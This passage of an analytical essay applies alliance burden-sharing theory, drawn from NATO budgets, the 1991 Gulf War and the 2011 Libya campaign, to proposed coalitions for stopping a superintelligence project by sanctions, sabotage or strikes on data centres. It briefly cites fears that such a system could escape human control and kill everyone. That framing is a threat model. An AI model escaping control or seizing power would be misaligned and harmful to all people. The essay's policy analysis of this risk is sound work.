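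The two countries together would gain from a much larger effort. Another unit is worth 9/√Q to them combined, which equals its cost when Q is 81. The leader stops well short of 81 because it pays for every unit but gets only two-thirds of the benefit.

Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is for allies to split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to how much each benefits from it. If the partner pays a third of each unit, the leader's price drops to two-thirds and the leader wants 81 units, since 6/9 is two-thirds. The partner also wants 81. The table compares this outcome with the original one, and with one in which the partner helps pay only for units beyond the first 36.

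| | Leader pays for everything | Partner pays a third of every unit | Partner pays a third of units beyond 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 36 | 81 | 81 |
| Leader's benefit | 72 | 108 | 108 |
| Leader's cost | 36 | 54 | 66 |
| Leader's net gain | 36 | 54 | 42 |
| Partner's benefit | 36 | 54 | 54 |
| Partner's cost | 0 | 27 | 15 |
| Partner's net gain | 36 | 27 | 39 |
| Combined net gain | 72 | 81 | 81 |

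Sharing the cost of every unit raises the combined gain from 72 to 81, but the leader gains 18 while the partner loses 9. A partner that understands the numbers will refuse unless the leader can put pressure on it or offers something in return. A fixed payment from the leader to the partner of between 9 and 18 would leave both better off. So would the arrangement in the last column, but the partner would have to believe that the leader would have supplied 36 units without help. The leader has a reason to claim a lower figure, because the partner would then share the cost of more units.

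Most of the 1991 pledges were fixed sums, and in the model a fixed sum does not change the size of the effort. A leader that receives 12 regardless of its effort still pays 1 for the next unit, so it still stops at 36. Taken literally, the model implies that Japan and Germany were repaying the United States for a war it would have fought anyway. Saudi Arabia's open-ended promise of fuel, food and water, by contrast, lowered the cost of keeping each extra American unit in the desert. But the model leaves out Congress, which might have been less willing to support the war without a large foreign contribution.

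The example also assumes that everyone knows how much each country cares. In *Costs of Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Hinkley (1991) looked at what the allies had gained from the Gulf War in restored sovereignty, stability and secure oil. Hinkley concluded that nobody could measure these benefits well enough to show whose burden was disproportionate. A government that expects to pay according to how much it benefits will also be tempted to understate that benefit.

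### The evidence from NATO's budgets

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on the defence budgets of 14 NATO members in 1964. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. The rank correlation between economic size and that percentage was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest percentage, 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

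The better evidence comes from NATO's shared depots and pipelines, for which members had agreed to pay set percentages of any spending. Here smaller economies tended to pay more relative to their income, with a correlation of −0.54. Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States for each dollar of national income. Governments that spent little on their own forces paid readily under this different cost rule, so their low military spending is hard to blame on irresponsibility. But the facilities were in continental Europe, where the host countries earned foreign currency from building them and would eventually own them, so the cost rule may only partly explain the pattern of payments.

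A third finding was that in 1961 the UN's larger members came closer to paying their full assessments than the smaller ones did. This is no longer true of the two largest contributors to peacekeeping.

The theory allows one large exception for all-out war, in which a country may want so much defence that it does not cut its own effort when an ally does more. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while the United States was mobilising. Kuwait was in a similar position in 1990, and Saudi Arabia nearly was, so their large payments do not count against the theory.

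### Pressure and private benefits

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a large ally had little power to make a small one pay. Its threat to stop defending the small ally is hard to believe, since conquering that ally would strengthen the common enemy. The political scientist Brian Blankenship, however, argues in *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, published in The National Interest, that pressure works when allies fear that the United States will abandon them. But American governments do not always want it to work, because allies that can defend themselves have less reason to follow American wishes.

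The main revision of the 1966 model adds benefits that only the contributor receives. In *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, Sandler and Murdoch (2000) describe a version in which military spending produces several kinds of benefit at once. Nuclear weapons mostly produce deterrence, which can cover every ally. Soldiers stationed on one border leave fewer for the others, so an ally without its own soldiers may go unprotected. Some forces help only the country that owns them, as British troops in the Falklands did. The larger the share of benefits that a country can get only by contributing, the less it should free-ride.

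This fits much of NATO's history. The smaller members could free-ride most easily while the alliance relied on American nuclear weapons. From 1967 NATO planned to meet an attack with conventional forces first, which gave each member more reason to maintain its own. For 1990 to 1999, Sandler and Murdoch found no significant link between a member's income and the share of it spent on defence. They expected the imbalance to return as NATO grew and took on crises beyond its territory. As Gates complained, the American share of the alliance's military spending did rise, though the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan account for part of the increase.

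In the worked example, when the leader supplies 36 units, the partner values one more unit at half its cost, so a private benefit worth slightly more than the other half is enough to make the partner contribute. The leader then cuts its own supply by the amount the partner adds, as long as the leader is still supplying something. A partner recruited this way saves the leader money without increasing the joint effort. The debt relief and trade favours that Henke documents are private benefits of this kind.

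Leading states also receive private benefits. *Power, contribution and dependence in NATO burden sharing* argues that the power to define NATO's purpose compensates the United States for its larger material contribution. If so, comparing defence budgets overstates how badly the United States fares in the alliance.

The basic model also assumes that one ally's effort can perfectly replace another's, which was untrue in Libya. American tankers made Danish F-16s more useful, which gave Denmark more reason to fly them. Sandler and Murdoch describe a similar effect in NATO after 1967, when nuclear and conventional forces had to work together. A leader that wants its partners to do more may therefore do better to supply what they lack than to do the whole job or nothing. Obama's decision to keep American tankers in the Libya campaign but withdraw most of the strike aircraft fits this logic, whether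 or not he reasoned that way.

### Six countries in the Gulf War

Bennett, Lepgold and Unger (1994), in *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War*, tested the main explanations in six countries: the United States, Britain, France, Egypt, Germany and Japan. They asked whether a country's contribution reflected its relative size, the threat it saw from Iraq, its dependence on the United States, or its domestic institutions and politics. They also considered bargaining inside each government, but had little evidence on it.

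The argument about dependence starts from two fears that the political scientist Glenn Snyder described. An ally may fear that its protector will abandon it, or will drag it into somebody else's war. The more the ally needs its protector, the more the first fear outweighs the second, so a dependent ally should contribute even to a war it would rather avoid.

Relative size explains the American contribution well. The United States was the largest member and carried a disproportionate share of the cost. Domestic institutions also gave Bush considerable freedom. In October 1990 Baker told senators that the administration would consult Congress about going to war but would not seek its permission. Bush did, however, ask for a vote in January.

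Size doesn't explain the other five well, because each could have left the work to the Americans and none did. Britain was the first country to join the multinational force, and by the end of August its prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was criticizing other Europeans for doing too little. The opposition Labour Party broadly supported the government's policy, which made it easier to send troops.

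France contributed while trying to keep its distance from American policy. In September President François Mitterrand sent another 4,000 troops and, little more than a week later, proposed a peace plan. His defence minister had objected to turning the embargo into a blockade. One official suggested that some in France feared an American success would "leave no room for us to operate there". This fear was a private reason to fight, since France could protect its influence in the region only by taking part. In Niou and Zeigler's formal model, presented in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, rivalry between allies likewise makes them commit more to a common fight and free-ride less.

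Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had stronger regional reasons to oppose Iraq. Bennett and colleagues point out that teaching Iraq it could not attack its neighbours was worth more to nearby countries than to distant ones. Few Egyptians objected to defending Saudi Arabia, but many disliked the idea of fighting other Arabs alongside Western troops. Mubarak could largely override them, and he dismissed the commander of his forces in Saudi Arabia for speaking too mildly about Iraq. He also needed money, and the United States forgave Egypt's military debt, so we cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of the payment in this case.

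Germany and Japan depended heavily on the United States, but their publics and constitutions made it hard to send troops, so both gave money. Bennett and colleagues found that leaders caught between a protector's demands and a reluctant public generally did the same. They concluded that pressures from abroad, especially threat and dependence, explained why leaders wanted to contribute, while domestic politics better explained how much they could do and whether they sent soldiers or money. No single explanation worked for all six countries.

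Japan provides the strongest evidence that dependence on the United States led states to contribute. It was far from Iraq and could have let others protect its oil, so explanations based on threat and size both predicted a small contribution, yet it gave $13 billion. Bennett and colleagues do not call this a decisive test. Japan depended so much on American protection that its payment was less surprising, though a refusal would have badly damaged the theory. Former Japanese officials' accounts support this explanation, but it also spares them some of the blame for the decision.

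The study makes free-riding look rarer than it was because it covers only six countries, all of which contributed substantially. Even within the coalition, most countries sent no combat forces, which is what the 1966 model predicts for small states.

Adding the Gulf monarchies would not have helped much, because their payments fit both explanations equally well. Lee's study of states that followed the American lead in the crisis excludes the Arab contributors because they faced an intense threat from Iraq and depended heavily on the United States. A rich country with little to fear from Iraq is much more informative.

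Threat mattered less in Kosovo, the next large air war. David Auerswald's 2004 study of five NATO members found that threat explained their behaviour in the campaign poorly. Relative size explained it somewhat better, since stronger European states were more willing to contribute than weaker ones. Serbia could not threaten most NATO members directly, so governments had more freedom to decide whether the war was worth joining.

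### Left and right in the Libyan war

*NATO Burden Sharing in Libya* (Haesebrouck 2017) looks for combinations of reasons rather than a single one. It considers the benefits of free-riding, the threat from the crisis, each government's relationship with the United States, and each government's domestic constraints. Its method, qualitative comparative analysis, is useful when there are too many countries for detailed histories and too few for ordinary statistics.

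In the "fuzzy-set" version that Haesebrouck used, a researcher gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets a condition. A country that scores 0.8 for having a left-wing government and 0.6 for having useful forces scores 0.6 for the combination, because it meets both conditions only as fully as it meets the lower-scoring one. If either condition would be enough, the researcher uses the higher score. The researcher then checks whether countries with high scores for a combination also have high scores for participation.

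Haesebrouck found different patterns for left-wing and right-wing governments:

- Left-wing governments joined if they had the resources to help significantly with protecting civilians, and either valued their alliance with the United States highly or did not face an election soon.
- Right-wing governments joined only if the crisis threatened their country's interests or the operation could not succeed without them.

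Left-wing parties were more inclined to support the operation, contrary to the usual view that the right is readier to use force. The mandate may explain this, since a mission to protect civilians might appeal to people who would have opposed a war for oil or territory.

Several cases fit this explanation. Norway's Labour-led government had suitable aircraft and no national election until 2013. Portugal's Socialist government fell in March 2011, and the country stayed out. Poland's centre-right government also stayed out, as it faced little direct danger from Libya. Italy's right-wing government had a great deal at stake and eventually joined the bombing.

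Denmark is harder to fit. It had a centre-right government, and Libya posed no obvious threat to it. Calling its pilots critical to the operation because they dropped so many bombs would use the result to explain the decision. A definition of "critical" broad enough to include Denmark's six F-16s would also seem to include Germany's much larger air force, and Germany stayed out. Loyalty to allies is a more convincing explanation. Jens Ringsmose found that Danish defence spending during the Cold War followed pressure from larger allies more closely than the threat from the Soviet Union, which suggests that dependence on allies can matter to right-wing governments too.

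Another study, summarised by Peace Science Digest, compared members of the European Union and found that public opinion was decisive in whether they joined the Libyan intervention. The exceptions were Portugal, which stayed out during a political crisis despite public support, and Italy, which joined the strikes without it. The study's explanation is that Italy changed its mind because Qaddafi was clearly going to lose power. That is doubtful, because Italy announced the strikes in late April, when the rebels were still struggling and Tripoli was four months from falling. Italy's exposure to events in Libya seems a better explanation.

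The coalition against Islamic State, which began its air campaign in 2014, had the same gap between joining and fighting. More than sixty partners joined, but only a handful carried out air strikes. Haesebrouck's *Democratic Participation in the Air Strikes Against Islamic State* again finds that alliance politics, threat and domestic constraints combined to shape who took part.

### What a few coalitions can establish

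The studies agree most about leaders. Fang and Ramsay (2010), in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances*, use a formal model to show that the state that starts a joint action pays a disproportionate share of its cost. In 1991 the United States was both the initiator and the largest member, so it is impossible to tell from that war which role mattered more. The two roles were partly separate in Libya, where France and Britain pressed for the intervention but the United States still supplied most of the refuelling and surveillance. This suggests that size and capability matter even when another country takes the lead.

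Among the countries that joined, size explains less about which sacrificed most. Denmark spent a far larger share of its defence budget on the Libyan campaign than the United States did, the opposite of what the 1966 model would suggest for participants alone. Free-riding looks much more common when Germany, Poland and the other NATO members that stayed out are included.

Domestic politics and dependence on the United States recur as explanations of contributions to both wars, but the findings about threat and public opinion differ. Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. In their Gulf study, Bennett and colleagues tried to explain money, troops and diplomatic support, while Olson and Zeckhauser compared peacetime budgets. The measure of diplomatic support is also open to dispute, because Bennett and colleagues counted support for American policy. France's peace efforts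 might look more helpful if judged by the UN's resolutions.

A low defence budget is weak evidence of free-riding. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries in defence networks spend less, and that efficiency gains from cooperation explain more of the reduction than free-riding does. If two air forces share a training school, for example, both can cut their budgets without either exploiting the other.

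The small number of cases limits all these conclusions. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, but the Gulf study covered only six countries. Haesebrouck's Libyan results involve six conditions, which can combine in 64 ways, but NATO had only 28 members. Most combinations therefore never occurred, and changing one country's score could change the result. The decisions also weren't independent, since governments watched one another and responded to the same American requests.

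These studies can show that size alone does not explain who contributed, because rich and safe countries such as Japan paid large sums when they could have waited. But they cannot establish how much more Japan would have paid under twice the pressure, or whether a different prime minister would have sent troops. Bennett and colleagues left out leaders' beliefs because they could not get reliable inside information about such a recent and politically sensitive episode. Historians can now fill some of those gaps with declassified records, but they still have few comparable wars to study.

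Governments also change their contributions during a war. In a master's thesis on support for Ukraine, Scherbarth criticises earlier research for treating such support as static. The criticism also applies to research on Libya, where Italy, Norway and the United States all changed their roles during the campaign. A study that scores each country once can explain its overall contribution but not why that contribution changed.

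Several of these explanations do not easily account for Sweden's participation in Libya. Sweden was outside NATO, so it had no treaty guarantee of American protection to preserve, and it faced no direct threat from Qaddafi. It could easily have left the work to others, yet it quickly agreed to send fighter jets. The Swedish government may have wanted influence with NATO or experience for its pilots, both of which are private benefits. Members of parliament may also have thought that Libyan civilians needed protection, while being unwilling to let Swedish pilots bomb anyone.

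## Who would pay and who would be exposed in stopping an AI project

Some AI researchers want governments to be ready to stop an AI project by force, whether it belongs to a state or a company. They worry about superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They fear that a country with such a system could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and get everyone killed. Nobody has yet assembled a coalition to stop such a project. The main proposals cover in detail when states should act, but give much less detail on who would pay and whom the target might attack in return.

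### Three proposals for coercing an AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that if one country raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat should deter countries from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would escalate from covert disruption to open attacks on data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

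Each state in this scheme acts for itself, which implies that each would bear its own costs. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the scheme's critics at some length, but it does not estimate what an operation would cost or discuss which countries would suffer if the target retaliated. It does explain that the targets are vulnerable because the hardware costs billions of dollars and the buildings are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily.

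The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, prefers a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft, under which the United States and China would take the lead. Members would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit the largest models passed years ago. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If there is credible evidence that any country is heading for superintelligence, a member may take "Protective Actions" against it. These range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, and would normally follow sanctions and other pressure.

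Under Article III of the draft, the members of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay the coalition's regular budget in shares that they set themselves. Article XII, which authorises the attacks, has no rule about who pays for them or who compensates a country that suffers retaliation. Members promise not to punish one another for a justified attack, but this does not protect them from a target outside the treaty. Most of the intelligence would come from members' own spies. Article X encourages members to help watch countries outside the agreement but does not oblige them to, much as Resolution 1973 only called on states to assist with the fighting in Libya.

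In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI also compares its plan with wartime coalitions of rivals, from Athens and Sparta against Persia to the Allies of the Second World War. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual national income. MIRI expects that preventing superintelligence would cost far less, though it gives no figure. The comparison shows, as MIRI intends, that frightened governments will accept enormous expense, but it doesn't show how they would divide it.

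A companion article by MIRI, on countries that stay outside the treaty, deals more directly with burden-sharing. Monitoring non-members costs money, and the work is heaviest at the start, when there are few members to do it and many countries to monitor. This burden would deter small countries from joining, because they have small economies and little intelligence capacity. MIRI therefore wants the rich founders to do most of the early monitoring and help poorer members with their costs. Members would also get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, while non-members would lose access to chips and face bans on their AI services. These are private benefits of the kind the alliance models describe.

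*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement among middle powers, meaning countries that cannot win an AI race. It does not assume that any superpower will cooperate at first. Members would begin with export controls on AI hardware and software, then move to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation as a project crossed agreed limits. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so that the first country to sign would not face a superpower alone.

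All members would impose each penalty together, to spread any retaliation across the whole group. This is the most explicit answer in the three proposals about who would face retaliation, but it is too hopeful, because the target decides whom to punish. A superpower could cut off trade with one member and offer another an exemption, and the group would have to hold together while its members suffered very unequal losses.

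None of these coalitions is close to existing. Scher and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for their treaty, and they repeated this in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

### Whether rivals can see each other's projects

Before a coalition can share the cost of stopping a project, it has to know that the project exists and is dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could know this reliably. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives four reasons:

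- Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms matter too and are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less hardware than they expected.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- Many laboratories do the work, often at several sites each.
- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so the monitoring could itself start a confrontation.

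A government with poor intelligence about AI projects can miss a dangerous one or attack a harmless one. In Arnold's hypothetical scenario, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with the race to superintelligence in general and would remain without their plan. They argue that frightened governments would be more likely to attack by mistake without warnings, inspections and agreed limits. They also expect the dangerous final stage, in which AI systems do AI research without human help, to last months or years, which would leave time to respond. They think a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have never specified which cyberattack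 on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

They are right that giving up deterrence would not give anyone better information. But their reply works best for a single state acting on its own information. A partner asked to send money or lend an airfield will want to see the evidence, and an intelligence agency may refuse to show it, as happened with the American target folders in Libya.

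Karl Mueller, who edited the RAND book on Libya, also wrote a critique of MAIM with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a threat of sabotage might not deter a determined rival. The rival would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or ignored the threat and was attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope no attack came. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that carried on would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. That may be so, but a coalition whose threat had failed would have to attack or back down, and its members would have to divide the cost of any attack.

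### Cost, scarce capabilities and retaliation

MIRI's list of wartime coalitions does not include those that fought in the Gulf War in 1991 or Libya in 2011. Any lessons about AI from those two wars are therefore inferences from history and not part of the proposals' own case.

The direct cost of an operation against an AI project would probably be small compared with that of the Gulf War, which was expensive mainly because it needed an army of half a million. A cyber operation needs no army, and an air attack on a few buildings would be more like the much cheaper campaign in Libya. Such an operation could still turn into a much larger conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals in any other way.

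The treaty and the middle-power plan would have a different kind of cost, forgone business. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks at 1.4% of national income in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than $400 billion a year, or about three times what the allies gave the United States for the Gulf War, in today's money. A long halt would put much of this investment at risk, and none of the loss would appear in a defence ministry's accounts. The closest parallel from 1990 is Turkey, whose losses from the embargo on Iraq continued for years after the aid stopped.

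In both wars the United States supplied what no other country could. A coalition trying to stop an AI project by cutting off its chips would depend on several countries. According to MIRI, American companies design most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and one American and two South Korean companies dominate the market for the necessary memory. A Dutch refusal could therefore hold up an export ban as effectively as the loss of American tanker aircraft would have held up the bombing of Libya. Being able to refuse gives the Dutch government a great deal of bargaining power, and Henke's work on earlier coalitions suggests that governments in that position ask for something in return for cooperating.

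But a country that already has its chips can use them until they break down or become obsolete. To stop its project, a coalition would need excellent intelligence and people able to disrupt the work, and MIRI's draft relies heavily on the American and Chinese intelligence services for this. The coalition in Libya was short of targeting specialists, who took more than a year to train, so a group of middle powers that waits for a crisis before building such a service may not have time.

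Retaliation would be harder to predict than in the Gulf War or Libya. Iraq had no good way to attack Japan or Germany, and Qaddafi never carried out his threats against Europe. A government that can run a leading AI project probably also has skilled hackers, long-range missiles and enough trade to hurt its customers by withholding exports. It could reach any member of the coalition, and would have good reason to choose one that was close, weak or wavering.

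Taiwan would be in particular danger because its factories are essential to any control of chips and it lies off the coast of China, which claims it as its own territory. Countries that host foreign data centres would be exposed too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may take more interest in these sites as a way to hurt a rival. A host could end up in the position of the Gulf states during the Iran war.

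### Disagreement about the threat

Nobody in 1990 seriously disputed that Iraq had invaded Kuwait. In Libya the danger was a massacre that had not yet happened, and people still argue about how likely it was. A coalition to stop an AI project would have to act on an even more disputed prediction, about a technology that its own members might be making money from.

The proposals describe different threats. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about loss of control, but their plan depends mainly on each state's fear that a rival will dominate it. On that view, Japan or Britain might fear a Chinese superintelligence and worry much less about an American one. Scher and colleagues think everybody dies no matter who builds superintelligence. The middle-power plan combines the two fears. Governments could sign the same agreement for these different reasons and then disagree about the first real case,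 as the coalition in Libya did over whether it was protecting civilians or removing Qaddafi.

MIRI accepts part of this. It thinks it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal while the other merely has doubts, and that some governments and companies will openly oppose a halt. It concedes that critics could call the threat unclear, or say that it is not really an external enemy. It expects the danger to become clearer with time. That could well happen, but the clearer evidence would come from more powerful AI systems, so the coalition might agree only when the project was close to succeeding and the attack was most dangerous.

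### The usual leader is a likely target

Both wars depended on the United States, which also has most of the world's large AI data centres. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Data Centers* as of the end of November 2026, and gives each site's computing capacity as an equivalent number of H100 chips. The figure for the Chinese site, included for comparison, comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

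| Data centre | Main company or companies | Location | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Tennessee | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI and Oracle | Texas | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic and Amazon | Indiana | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia | 769,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei | Inner Mongolia, China | 81,000 |

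On 6 November Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. By the end of the month, growth at Colossus 2 had reduced that figure to about 5.5%. The largest sites will probably remain American for some time, because the five largest planned for 2027 and 2028 in Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* are all American.

These lists may be incomplete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its database consists mostly of American sites and covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. But other sources also find the United States far ahead of China. Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts only three Chinese sites in the top sixty. Epoch has also used customs records to track chips leaving Taiwan, where nearly all advanced chips are packaged. A Taiwanese news report on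 that work, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives the United States 72% of the computing capacity acquired since 2022 and 78% of that acquired in the first half of 2026, while China has about 10%.

If a country does race dangerously to build superintelligence, it is quite likely to be the United States, and 1991 and 2011 would then be of limited use as precedents. A coalition against an American project could not use American tankers, satellites or analysts. It could not get a Security Council mandate either, because the United States has a veto. Japan paid in 1991 largely because it depended on American protection, and that dependence would now give it a strong reason to stay out.

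If the United States instead led a coalition against another country's project, its partners would ask why they should pay to stop abroad what American companies were doing at home. They might suspect that they were paying to protect an American lead. MIRI's draft deals with this objection best, since it would require the United States and China to halt their own projects before they stopped anyone else's. That requirement also makes the draft very hard to put into effect, because the two countries with the most to give up would have to agree first.

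### An invented operation

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the cost a fund like the one in 1991 could leave uncovered. Ten countries of equal size want to stop an AI project, and each would gain $10 billion from success. The operation costs $5 billion. There is a one-in-four chance that the target retaliates and does $160 billion of damage. Three quarters of that damage would fall on one of the ten, a neighbour of the target, and the rest would be divided equally among the other nine.

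A one-in-four chance of losing $160 billion is an expected loss of $40 billion, and the direct cost of $5 billion brings the total to $45 billion. The 1991 fund repaid the United States for what its forces spent, so a similar fund would share out only the $5 billion. Each country would bear its own part of the $40 billion expected loss, and the neighbour's part would be $30 billion. The table shows the expected cost to each country, in billions of dollars, under three arrangements.

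| Arrangement | Exposed neighbour | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One of the others attacks and pays alone | 30.0 | 6.1 for the attacker, 1.1 for the other eight |
| All ten split the direct cost | 30.5 | 1.6 |
| All ten split the direct cost and the damage | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The operation would bring the group $100 billion of benefit for an expected cost of $45 billion. But if the members split only the direct cost and not the damage from retaliation, the neighbour would bear an expected $30.5 billion to gain $10 billion. It would then have strong reason to refuse the use of its airspace or warn the target, and would join willingly only if the chance of retaliation were below about 8%. The group of ten as a whole would still gain more than it lost on average at any chance up to 59%.

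The neighbour's real position might be worse than this, because the example puts a price on every loss. King Hussein of Jordan stayed out of the Gulf War coalition partly because he might have lost his throne by joining. If the target had nuclear weapons and used them, compensation would hardly matter.

### Promises made in advance

Raising the $5 billion should be the easy part, judging by how reliably the donors of 1991 paid the United States. An AI coalition could avoid quarrels like those over Japanese and South Korean money by agreeing in writing on the currency, recipient and payment date before any crisis.

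Members would find it harder to agree on what triggers the payment. If every member has to confirm that a project has crossed the limit, one doubtful or frightened government can block the money. If the payment is automatic, the members may finance an attack on what turns out to be an ordinary cloud service. A sensible compromise would be to pay for surveillance automatically and for an attack only after a vote.

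MIRI's draft relies on assessed contributions from the United States and China for its regular budget. A legal duty to pay would help less than it seems, because both countries already fall behind on the dues they legally owe for UN peacekeeping.

### A compensation fund for the exposed

A fund that covered losses from retaliation would do more to change the neighbour's mind. For all ten countries to bear equal losses after an attack, the other nine would have to pay the neighbour $104 billion, about three quarters of what the allies gave the United States in 1991, in today's money. They would have to raise the money just after the target had done more than $4 billion of damage to each of them.

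The *expected* payment is only $26 billion, since there is a three-in-four chance that the fund pays nothing. But it would not be enough for the coalition to set aside $26 billion. An ordinary insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of separate houses, whereas this fund would cover a single event and would need either nothing or $104 billion.

The neighbour would also have to believe that the money was coming. By October 1991, about 65% of the aid promised to countries hurt by the embargo on Iraq had reached them. If the neighbour expected to receive the same share, even a promise to cover its entire $120 billion loss would leave it $1 billion worse off, on average, than if the operation never took place. The 65% figure may be too low, because donors were still paying out aid then, but a country with damaged ports and power stations cannot wait years for the money.

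The donors of 1991 also knew that they might need the American army again, but nobody would need the neighbour again once it had taken the blow. The members should therefore deposit much of the money beforehand, where no member can withdraw it alone. They would also have to agree on who measures the damage.

### Pooled surveillance and cyber capabilities

Better information may be the most useful thing a coalition could buy together. In the example, an attack on a harmless project costs the ten countries an expected $45 billion and gains them nothing. If better surveillance had a one-in-ten chance of preventing such a mistake, they could spend up to $4.5 billion on it without an expected loss.

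Fairly small countries could do some of the work. Epoch finds data centres and estimates their size from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its estimates of a site's power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Ten governments could surely do at least as well as one research group. They could not tell from a photograph what the chips are doing, since a single site may train new models for one customer while using existing models to answer everyday questions for another. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors inside, which is a good solution for countries that have agreed to let them in.

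The ability to disrupt a project would be much harder to pool. A state that shows its partners how it would get into a rival's systems risks a leak, which would let the rival fix the weakness. Governments would probably keep these abilities to themselves and share only the results with the coalition, as the United States did with much of its intelligence on Libya. The other members would then depend on whichever country had the best hackers. If that country were the United States and the target were American, they would have no way to disrupt it. Middle powers that take their own plan seriously would therefore need a joint service that does not rely on American help.

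### A say for those who pay

MIRI's draft treaty gives control of the coalition to the countries that fund it. The members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget, make decisions by consensus and can each veto the coalition's technical staff. This improves on 1991, when Japan paid $13 billion and had very little influence over the war. But a member can attack without the council's prior approval. The council reviews the attack for compliance with the treaty afterwards, which may be too late for a country that has already suffered retaliation.

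A neighbour exposed to the damage needs a vote because of what it could lose, regardless of how much it has paid. In the example, all ten countries contribute equally to the $5 billion, so if votes depended only on payment, nine of them could approve an operation that leaves the tenth with most of the damage.

A veto would force the others to make the neighbour a decent offer. For it to break even, they would have to credibly promise it about $82 billion in the event of retaliation. But the neighbour could also use its veto to demand nearly all of the roughly $75 billion that the other nine together expect to gain from going ahead. NATO's practice over Libya suggests a compromise in which a country can forbid the use of its own aircraft and territory but cannot stop the others. The neighbour would still be exposed if the target retaliated regardless of who had refused.

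Votes also take time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years of warning, but they quote David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, as thinking the final stage might last only days or weeks. If he is right, governments would have to settle the limits, the payments and the compensation before any project came near those limits.

### Cheap attacks and easy money

The most obvious objection is that a state with good hackers may not need a coalition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a regime of threatened sabotage could arise without explicit coordination between countries, though the paper also favours agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise think that the simplest forms of deterrence need no new treaty. The invented figures partly support this view. A country that attacked alone would face an expected cost of $6.1 billion for a gain of $10 billion, so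 it would go ahead without anyone else's money.

The neighbour would still face its expected loss of $30 billion, and nobody would have had to ask it. The less an attack costs the attacker, the less reason the attacker has to bargain with the countries that might suffer for it. Gulf governments say this is roughly what happened to them in 2026. Even if the attack did not require a coalition, one might be the only way for exposed countries to get protection or payment.

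Easier financing might also lead to more attacks, including attacks on harmless projects. Suppose the ten members in the example are unsure whether the project is dangerous, and stopping a harmless one is worth nothing. A country acting and paying alone would need to be at least 61% sure of the danger for an attack to be worthwhile. If all ten split the direct cost, each of the nine safer countries would favour an attack once it was 16% sure. If they also split the damage, every country would need to be 45% sure, which is also the point at which the ten gain as a group.

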